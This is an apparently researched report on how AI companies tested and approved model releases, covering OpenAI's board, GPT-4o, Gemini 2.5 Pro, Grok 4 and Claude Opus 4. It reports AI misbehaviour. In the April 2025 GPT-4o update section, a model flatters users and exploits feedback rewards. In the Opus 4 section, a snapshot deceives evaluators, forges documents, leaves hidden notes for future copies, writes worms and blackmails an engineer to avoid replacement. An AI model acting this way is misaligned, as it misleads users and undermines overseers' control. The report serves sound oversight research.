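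### What OpenAI's directors could oversee

The directors' trouble with releases began before GPT-4 came out. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness. But Toner had given a similar account in a May 2024 podcast interview, saying that the directors learned of ChatGPT from Twitter. ChatGPT ran on an older-generation model, and OpenAI presented it as a research preview, which may explain why nobody thought to tell them.

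Toner's broader complaint, Quartz reported, was that Altman had misled the board "on multiple occasions" about how the company was handling its safety procedures. In the podcast interview, she said that directors with inaccurate information could not tell how well the procedures worked or what needed to change. McCauley similarly said under oath that OpenAI's structure, in which a nonprofit board controlled a business, depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

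On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. WilmerHale, the law firm that later investigated for OpenAI's new board, concluded that a breakdown of trust led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This finding counts against the popular story that the directors fired Altman to stop a dangerous model. It is still compatible with Toner's complaint, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive's reports about safety without believing that any model is unsafe.

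Altman's dismissal lasted only days. Sutskever testified that executives told the directors OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She testified that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". After staff protests and pressure from Microsoft, the board reinstated Altman, and Toner and McCauley left. Campbell testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

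The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but this power was poorly suited to overseeing releases. Using it put the whole company at risk, so they could hardly do so every time they suspected that someone had skipped a review. They also used it badly. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo had suggested several people the directors might talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had talked to them. If the directors had asked Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, they could have tested one of the memo's central accusations before acting on it.

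Under the beta version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published a month after the crisis, the Safety Advisory Group would send its reports "concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors", as quoted by ETV Bharat. A chief executive could therefore no longer keep test results from the directors by leaving them out of a briefing. The 2025 version dropped this simultaneous delivery.

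### GPT-4o and one week of testing

GPT-4o, which handles speech and images as well as text, was the first major model to launch under the beta rules. OpenAI's leaders set a launch date in May 2024. Two months later the Washington Post, citing three anonymous sources, reported that members of the safety staff had felt pressure to rush the new catastrophic-risk tests to meet that date. The sources said OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, and one of them told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." The Sun Journal also carried the Post's article, and Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* repeated the claim about the party.

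The testing lasted a week, as The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly squeezed through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* also reported. A representative of OpenAI's Preparedness team confirmed this figure to the Post, which makes it firmer than most anonymous claims. The representative said a week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the schedule was tight and that OpenAI was rethinking its approach. A company spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. The spokesperson also said the company had run extensive internal and external tests to meet its commitments to the White House, and had held back some audio and visual features for further safety work.

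The Preparedness representative also described how the team had prepared. In April, seeing that time would be short, the team agreed on a fallback with company leaders, including Murati. If tests of the final model turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held dry runs, booked human evaluators in advance, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

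These preparations make the week look less reckless than the party invitations do. The team had already tested an earlier version, so it had a good idea of what to expect from the final one, and even the employees who complained had expected the model to pass. The fallback also meant that the company could respond to an alarming result by changing versions, without cancelling the launch. But the plan also protected the launch date, which left little time to investigate a result that was merely puzzling, like the 67% score in the earlier example. The warning to the Safety Advisory Group is more troubling, because that group's job was to interpret the results for the people who would decide on the release.

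OpenAI's claim that it kept its commitments is probably correct, though critics can still argue that a week was too short. The White House commitments of July 2023 called for internal and external testing before release but did not specify how long it should take. The beta framework let OpenAI deploy a model whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and GPT-4o met that standard. According to the GPT-4o system card, outside testers began work on early versions in March, about ten weeks before the launch.

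The Preparedness team tested GPT-4o, and the Safety Advisory Group had to assess the evidence quickly. Leadership had the authority to decide on release and launched the model on 13 May. The board could have reversed that decision, though it did not form its Safety and Security Committee until two weeks later. The known consequences were unfavourable press and the company's promise to do better. OpenAI published the system card in August, so the public could use the model for almost three months before it could read the full results.

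### From months to days

For GPT-4, by contrast, OpenAI hired about 50 academics and other experts to probe the model over six months, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI's red team* (2023). One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got the model to suggest a new nerve agent, and gave it plug-ins to search scientific papers and other sources. Such work takes time because testers first have to work out which dangers to look for.

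In April 2025 the same newspaper reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, down from several months. Its sources were eight people familiar with the testing, most of them anonymous. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. A person who had tested GPT-4 recalled that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work.

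OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the paper that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation explains part of the change, because a team that has written a test for one model can run it on the next in hours. Comparing the six months spent on GPT-4 with the single week of Preparedness tests on GPT-4o also exaggerates the cut, because those six months included a lot of open-ended exploration. But automated tests mostly detect dangers that someone has already identified. If some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities took skilled people two months to find, running known tests faster would not have found them sooner.

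METR supported the anonymous sources' complaint under its own name when o3 came out a few days later. It wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that more effort might have drawn out better performance. Anthropic also left its testers, Apollo and the UK institute, little time with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

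## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4: releases ahead of the published evidence

OpenAI published the full test results for GPT-4o almost three months after launching it. In 2025 Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also released new models to the public before publishing any safety results. A company that does this may not have run the tests, may have run them and withheld the results, or may have found something worrying and launched anyway. The news site Transformer pointed out in *Google breaks its promises* that without a model card, nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro at all.

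### How the Gemini evidence came out

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model. Within days it had opened the model to all its free users, who numbered hundreds of millions, according to TIME. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, told Fortune magazine that the company had run development and assurance evaluations before the release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published a model card, as Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025).

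Google published the first model card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Much of it described the model's abilities. Its safety figures came from automated tests that compared the model with Gemini 1.5 Pro on measures such as forbidden content and the tone of refusals. Google listed dangerous-capability evaluations among its pre-release tests but gave no results from them and promised a report soon. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager".

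On 28 April Google expanded the card to 17 pages and added results on dangerous capabilities. In an update on 9 May, it reported that the model had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind sets these thresholds well below its critical capability levels. For cyberattacks, the critical level is the ability to cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. In a new test, the March version had solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges, which Google set at the level of an experienced professional. Google concluded that the model was below the critical level but that a revision in the next few months might reach it. It was preparing to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

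*Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report published in late June, gave a fuller account of the outside testing. Google had paid several unnamed groups to probe the model for several weeks with black-box access. The groups wrote their own reports, but Google's experts rated the severity of the findings and judged whether they crossed a critical level. In one exercise, specialists role-played attackers planning a chemical or biological mission. They found the model's answers accurate in places but too general to enable a malicious actor. All the groups tested a version dated 6 May rather than the final one, and their findings came too late to inform the release decision in March.

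### Google's "experimental" label

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google had not published a model card because the release was experimental, meant to reach people in a limited way and collect feedback. Doshi said the company had already run safety tests and would publish a card when the model went into production.

That argument is weak for a model that Google had just given to every free user, though it would be good for one in a trial with a few thousand volunteers, because a label does not reduce the number of people who could misuse the model. Google also published both the first model card and the fuller one while the model was still a preview, so it evidently did not need to wait for the final version.

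On 29 August, 60 UK parliamentarians rejected the label in *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. They accused Google DeepMind, which Hassabis runs, of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that Google and other developers had signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The companies had promised to test models before deploying them, be open about the testing, and explain what part outsiders such as governments played in it. The parliamentarians asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timetable for safety reports, and say who outside the company tested each model and when.

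Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its testers included the UK AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It told TIME that its testers also included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it told the magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after the 25 March release.

The parliamentarians' case is strongest on outside testing. In April, Google did not answer journalists who asked whether the institute was involved, although it had promised to explain this. The complaint about publication is less clear-cut, because the passages quoted in the letter set no deadline, and by August Google had published a technical report with several pages on outside testing, which the letter does not mention.

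### What Google had tested by 25 March

Google had almost certainly run its ordinary content-safety tests but not published them. Its spokesperson claimed this within days, and the first card contained results. It is less clear when Google ran the dangerous-capability tests, which the spokesperson's April statement did not specifically mention. In the April card, Google listed them among the activities held "prior to release". In the May update, it dropped that phrase and moved the tests to their own section, where it said that evaluations of the older Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

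Google plausibly launched Gemini 2.5 Pro partly on the strength of the previous model's results and finished testing the new one afterwards. In April, Bankston had suggested that the testing might be incomplete, but allowed that Google might have finished it and be withholding the results. Relying on the older model is somewhat defensible because the alert thresholds are supposed to leave enough room for one round of progress between tests. They did this time, since the new model reached an alert level but not a critical one. But the method assumes that progress is gradual, and Google described 2.5 Pro as a marked improvement in all areas.

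There is no public sign that Google ignored a result, and an alert alone does not block a release under its framework. The framework leaves open who decides on a release, but in the card Google named its Responsibility and Safety Council as the body that "made release decisions". Google did not say who sat on the council or whether anyone on it had wanted to delay the release.

### Grok 4 and its missing card

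xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 in a livestream that promoted its benchmark scores, as described in Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). xAI had signed the Seoul commitments too, but it published no system card. It did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a card existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

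Researchers at competing companies objected publicly. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Boaz Barak of OpenAI made a similar complaint, pointing out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's DeepSeek usually publish such information, as Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reported. OpenAI had itself been late with the safety report for its Deep Research tool, publishing it 22 days after the tool's release that February.

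Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, denied that the company had skipped safety testing. He wrote that it had run "dangerous capability evals" but gave no results.

xAI did respond about Grok 4's behaviour. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found a meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler", after an earlier version had praised Hitler that same week. When users asked for its opinions, it sometimes looked up what Musk thought. xAI said that it had investigated at once, changed the model's instructions and published the changes. Earlier testing could hardly have caught the surname problem, because the meme was only days old. The searches for Musk's views are more telling. Anyone who asked the model about a few political controversies might have noticed them, so either xAI's testers missed the behaviour or nobody fixed it before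 the launch.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. Nine days later TIME was still reporting that xAI had released no safety report for the model. In the card, xAI named biology as the area of highest concern. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4 scored 60% through the developer interface and 71% in the consumer version, while human experts scored about 22%. xAI had therefore added filters against requests related to biological and chemical weapons. It judged the overall risk of misuse and loss of control to be low.

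xAI reported that Grok 4 answered no more than 1% of harmful requests in its refusal tests, even when testers used jailbreaks. Microsoft, which sells access to the model, was less impressed. On its product page for *Grok 4*, Microsoft warns customers that its own evaluations found the model less aligned than others it offers in the same way, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. The two companies may have tested different setups, since xAI's good results depended heavily on safety instructions that it added to each conversation.

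### What xAI had tested by 9 July

Hendrycks's statement suggests that xAI probably ran at least some dangerous-capability tests, although it is one adviser's word and he gave no scores or dates. The card doesn't give the dates either. xAI reported there on the versions "now available to our customers" and did not claim to have tested them before the launch. It did make that claim a month later in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). xAI therefore probably ran tests that it did not publish, but nobody outside the company can tell how many of the August results it had in July.

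The card gives no date for the biological filters, so the charge that xAI ignored its own evidence is neither proved nor ruled out. If the filters were already running on 9 July, xAI had acted on its test results but failed to publish them. If xAI added them in August, people had been using Grok 4 for weeks without a safeguard that xAI later thought it needed, either because the tests came too late or because xAI launched despite the results.

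It is just as hard to find out who inside xAI could have objected. The model card doesn't describe any internal recommendation on whether to launch. Neither the card nor the company's framework names anyone who approves releases or gives safety staff a right to delay a model. Hendrycks, an adviser, could vouch that tests took place, but that doesn't necessarily mean he had any say in what the company did with the results.

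### What a late card leaves out

When a company publishes its evidence after launch, outsiders can't object before the release decision is made, and they may never learn what evidence the decision-makers saw. Google's April and May cards give different figures for the same March model. In April, the model's rate of forbidden text answers was 3.6 percentage points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's; in May, the difference was 7.0 points. Its advantage in following instructions safely fell from 12.6 points to 4.3. Google said it had improved the tests, which is a good reason to change the figures, but someone who reads only the May card cannot tell which results the council saw in March. The problem is worse with Grok 4, because xAI changed the model's instructions after launch and then published results for the product as it stood in August.

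Earlier publication would only partly solve this. A company could publish a model card on launch day based on tests it had finished that morning, long after everyone had committed to the date. The parliamentarians' request for exact testing dates is therefore more useful than their request for a publishing timetable, and it ought to cover internal tests and safeguards as well as outsiders' work. A page of dated results at launch would have answered most of the questions about both models, without requiring either company to delay the launch until a full technical report was ready.

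### Later Gemini and Grok releases

Google has become quicker to publish its model cards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists the Gemini 3 Pro card as last updated on 18 November 2025, the day the model launched, so the card must have been available at launch.

xAI's record is less steady. It now trades as SpaceXAI, and it opened Grok 4.5 to the public on 9 July 2026, a date announced in PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026). Forkast, a news site, reported that the model came with no card and no safety benchmarks. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated five days later.

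| Model | Public release | First card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | August 2024 | Almost three months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days; 34 for dangerous-capability results |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.5 | 9 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 5 days |

The Grok 4.5 card is longer than its predecessor, and SpaceXAI says the results come from the final version it deployed unless noted otherwise. The biology section is still difficult to check. SpaceXAI described the model's knowledge of dangerous biology as "solid but sub-threshold" without giving the threshold. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the virology test. A year earlier, xAI had described similar scores on a text-only version of the test as far above the level of human experts.

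SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026, and its card seems to have been public by the next day. On 21 September, SpaceXAI advertised its "best-calibrated safeguards to date" in *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). It is unclear whether Grok 4.7 had a card that day, or whether Gemini 4 had one at launch. Grok 4.8 was still in training on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

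## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' doubts and favourable measurements

OpenAI published two accounts of how it came to release an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. This makes the release easier to reconstruct than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, where outsiders had to guess what the companies knew at launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users.

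### What each check showed

OpenAI regularly updates the models in ChatGPT without renaming them. Its engineers test many small changes to the training separately, combine them in one model and evaluate the result. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how this worked in April, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The engineers built many candidates and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. They then tried these on some users, and the version that did best became known internally as HH.

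The review had four main parts. One of them, offline evaluations, tested the model on prepared sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. HH generally did well on these, including the ones about behaviour.

Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users, and also with the model's answers to people asking about suicide or health. OpenAI tested for some other misbehaviour, such as deception, but used the results mainly to track progress. It has not reported that HH failed any safety test. It reserved the catastrophic-risk tests, whose results go to the Safety Advisory Group, for potential frontier models.

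In the A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of people on other versions. Users liked HH. Four employees told the Times that people were also more likely to come back to it daily.

The remaining check, and the least formal, was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Experienced staff who knew how the company wanted its models to behave talked to the new model, and some of them thought something was wrong.

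None of the launch checks specifically measured flattery, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to flatter users, as Fortune pointed out. Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made this work part of the launch process. It explained that it had not focused on how many people were coming to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

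### The testers' warning and the decision to launch

OpenAI and its employees disagree about how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI, some testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. A member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

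Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test, or if OpenAI counted complaints about gushing language as complaints about tone. How specific the warning was matters because managers can do little about vague unease, but they can test for a specific behaviour that the company has already told its models to avoid. The employees may remember their warning as clearer than it was, and OpenAI had a reason to describe it as vaguer.

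OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call". OpenAI has not named the person who made the decision, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report who gave the final approval. The most likely decision-maker is Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update and whose product team paid close attention to how often people returned to the chatbot.

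Some people in the field suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, rejected this and blamed errors in training and evaluation. Lambert added that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies were not thinking about user retention at all. That may be true, but the Times' reporting shows that the product side measured retention and that HH did well on it. Commercial pressure could therefore have affected the choice between versions even if nobody asked for a flattering model.

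### Release and rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. On Friday, Altman wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users complained almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. On Tuesday Altman said that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow.

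OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that same day. The company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, but did not mention the testers' doubts. The software developer Willison (2025) found this account thin and welcomed the fuller one of 2 May, comparing it to a good report on a service outage.

Sycophancy remained a problem after the rollback. The restored version, known as GG, dated from late March, and Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. It made much the same trade-off again, this time knowing what was wrong with the model's behaviour.

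The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only about four days, so it can't account for most of these cases. It is also hard to tell how much any version of ChatGPT contributed to a particular crisis. Still, the cases show why a model's personality can be a safety matter.

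### Why the ratings were weak evidence

HH's flattery probably came from several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, the training system scores a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the ones that scored well. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Lambert suspects that the new signal was too easy to exploit. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases.

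The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this because it also counted thumbs up and thumbs down, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as a model exploiting the quirks of the people who rate it without giving them better answers.

A larger test would not have helped, because more ratings reduce random error but don't correct a measure that rewards the wrong thing. Suppose 10,000 users rate each version, and the new one gets a thumbs up 52% of the time against 50% for the old one. The standard error of the difference is about 0.7 percentage points, so a two-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the result would look the same whether users preferred the new version because its answers were better or because it flattered them.

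The testers were few, and they could not say how large the fault was or how often it would appear, but they were judging the model against the behaviour OpenAI wanted. OpenAI had no rule for weighing their judgement against the ratings, so somebody had to improvise one. Lambert argues that AI researchers build their careers on improving measurable results and easily come to believe that the measurements cover everything important. OpenAI also wanted more people to return each day, which gave it another reason to favour the measurements.

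Some people like flattering chatbots. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour in about 10% of the online user discussions it studied. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying customers (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). OpenAI later scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, perhaps 100,000 people by Fortune's estimate (2026). The ratings for HH may therefore have accurately reflected what people enjoyed, but OpenAI mistakenly treated them as evidence that the model was good for those people.

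### How much weight an informal doubt deserves

There is a serious case for OpenAI's decision. Lambert points out that strange models are common in AI development, that testers can talk themselves into believing a model is good or bad, and that relying on such impressions feels risky. If testers find something odd in most updates, a company that stops for every doubt will release almost nothing. It would also put a few people's taste above the preferences of a much larger group.

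The strength of this argument depends on how often testers raise false alarms, which OpenAI has not published. Suppose ten of 100 updates have a serious behavioural fault, and testers raise doubts about nine of those ten and 27 of the 90 sound ones. Only a quarter of the 36 updates they doubt are then faulty. Cancelling all 36 would be wasteful, but a one-in-four chance of a serious fault justifies taking a few days to find out what the testers noticed, especially when a working version is already in service and users lose little by waiting.

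An informal doubt could therefore trigger an investigation without giving every tester a veto. A favourable measurement should settle the matter only if it could have detected the problem the testers had in mind, and the A/B test could not have. Someone could have asked the testers for examples, written a few dozen prompts that invited flattery, such as one about the soggy cereal café, and used them to compare HH with the version it was replacing.

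The best remaining defence of the release is that OpenAI could undo it, and did so within days. Releasing a change and watching for problems is often sensible with consumer software. It works less well when hundreds of millions of people get the change almost at once and some of them are asking for advice about their health or marriage, because a rollback does not undo decisions they have already made on that advice.

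### The promised launch-blocking rule

In its second account, OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. It would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or qualitative judgements, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

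OpenAI soon kept its promise about sycophancy tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. This was a better use of A/B testing than in April, because OpenAI examined the model's answers as well as users' reactions to them. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the tests relied on a similar score, GPT-5 may have improved partly by learning what the scorer penalised.

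OpenAI was slower to test for emotional reliance, although it had identified the missing test in May. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, reports results from two tests, one on emotional reliance and the other on delusions, psychosis and mania. Neither test existed when GPT-5 launched, so OpenAI released it without measuring two of the behaviours that most worried its critics. When OpenAI later tested the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model, only 51% of its answers met the company's rules in the first test and 27% in the second. An update on 3 October raised the figures to 98% and 93%. OpenAI had built the tests around difficult cases, so the low scores do not describe ordinary conversations.

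Pressure to increase use also returned. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of relying on user feedback and could now benefit from it again (article reposted by Low, 2025). One person who had worked on GPT-4o recalled that the approach had given daily use a "'wow' bump".

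The closest public test of the blocking rule came in August 2026, when OpenAI updated the GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 3.3% for the previous model to 9.9% for the updated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes this as a statistically significant decline in performance. The company released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in its online experiments. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

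OpenAI launched the model after an offline test had given a warning but online results looked good, which is close to the situation its 2025 promise described. In OpenAI's favour, this time it checked online for harmful answers, which is much more relevant than whether users liked the model, and the score on its standard self-harm test had barely changed. But dangerous conversations are rare, so a limited trial can easily miss an increase, and OpenAI did not publish the trial's size or results. In May 2026, it had also promised in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) to investigate similar disagreements. The 2025 promise set no threshold for blocking a launch, so the August release did not clearly break it.

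Neither of those 2026 cards has a section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may still test for it without publishing the scores. In September 2026 OpenAI described an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of its most advanced models because of how they behave. It is mainly aimed at models that might take harmful actions on their own. OpenAI has not publicly identified an update that it held back because testers disliked its personality.

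Legal proceedings may produce better evidence. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (June 2026) quotes OpenAI's first post-mortem as an admission and accuses the company of designing GPT-4o to maximise engagement. A second lawsuit, over the death of Alice Carrier, alleges that the behaviour that prompted the rollback was present throughout the months she used ChatGPT, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. These are allegations, and the passages about the April update rely on what OpenAI had already published. On 12 June 2026, 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena for records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records could show who approved HH and what the Model Behavior team had told them.

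## Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview: outside evaluators and Anthropic's decisions

The testers who doubted OpenAI's April 2025 update were employees, and the public learned of their doubts only after OpenAI rolled it back. Four weeks after that update, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card that included an objection from an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model and advised Anthropic not to deploy it. Anthropic corrected much of the behaviour Apollo had objected to and released a later version on 22 May. Anthropic itself judged that the objection no longer applied.

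### Apollo's tests of an early Opus 4

Opus 4 was the first model on which Anthropic ran a broad alignment assessment, a set of tests for deception, hidden goals and resistance to human control. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company contracted Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in the assessment. Apollo received an early snapshot of the model and looked for signs that the model would or could sabotage its developer. Most of the tests instructed the model to pursue some goal "at any cost".

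Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. It sometimes kept up a deception when testers asked about it afterwards. In some runs it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself or tried to write self-propagating worms. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed, and it judged the model too weak to cause a catastrophe this way. But it objected to how often the model schemed when deception was useful, and concluded, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

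The reference to internal use mattered in practice because Anthropic piloted Opus 4 with its own staff and with outsiders before the launch.

### The fixes and the missing retest

Anthropic replied that it had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests. It said most of it happened because early snapshots often obeyed harmful instructions in the system prompt. For example, a snapshot told to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets looked for weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other changes to the training, because it did not think the omission was the only cause.

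The changes had a large effect on the model's results in Anthropic's own tests. When a system prompt asked the model to help sell sham medical products, early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model returned to the much lower rate of earlier Claude models.

Anthropic also pointed out that Apollo's scenarios were artificial, with toy names for companies and no prompt that resembled an ordinary request for a helpful assistant. This is a fair reason not to treat Apollo's rates as forecasts of everyday behaviour, but it does not explain the difference from older models. Anthropic itself called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning".

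Anthropic then launched Opus 4 without results from Apollo's tests on the final model. The American and British government institutes tested Opus 4 before release but concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous capabilities. To assess deception, Anthropic relied mainly on running similar scenarios with its own automated auditing tool, and concluded that the final model behaved "roughly in line with other deployed models".

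Some other results in the card fit that conclusion poorly. In one fictional scenario, Opus 4 learned that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the replacement model shared its values, more often than its predecessors did. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the only alternative to blackmail was to accept being replaced. It described such extreme actions as rare in the final model but more common than in earlier ones.

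Repeating Apollo's tests would have been especially informative because Apollo had not shared their full details, as Anthropic (2025) later disclosed, so Anthropic could not have trained the model to pass them. Anthropic had, however, used its own auditing tool to create a few dozen training prompts. It argued that these were too few to distort the later results and found no appreciable change in the behaviour they targeted. Its argument is probably right, but readers have to rely on the company's account. A retest might not have taken long either, since Apollo's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few months later was brief.

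Anthropic did not strictly overrule Apollo, because Apollo's advice applied to a snapshot that never became the public model. But Apollo had no say in whether the fixes met its objection. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the advice on launch day, at a time when Google and OpenAI were being criticised for late or missing cards (Fortune, 2025). Without that disclosure, nobody outside the two organisations could have asked about a retest.

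The scaling policy gave the executives little guidance on Apollo's finding. Its capability thresholds covered weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research, so a high rate of deception in a model too weak to do great harm crossed neither. Anthropic concluded that the alignment concerns did not amount to a major new risk.

### The precautionary ASL-3 decision

The executives had much less discretion on biological weapons. Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and had released every earlier model under ASL-2. The next level, ASL-3, has a deployment standard meant to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and a security standard meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights. ASL-3 applied to any model that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical,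 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

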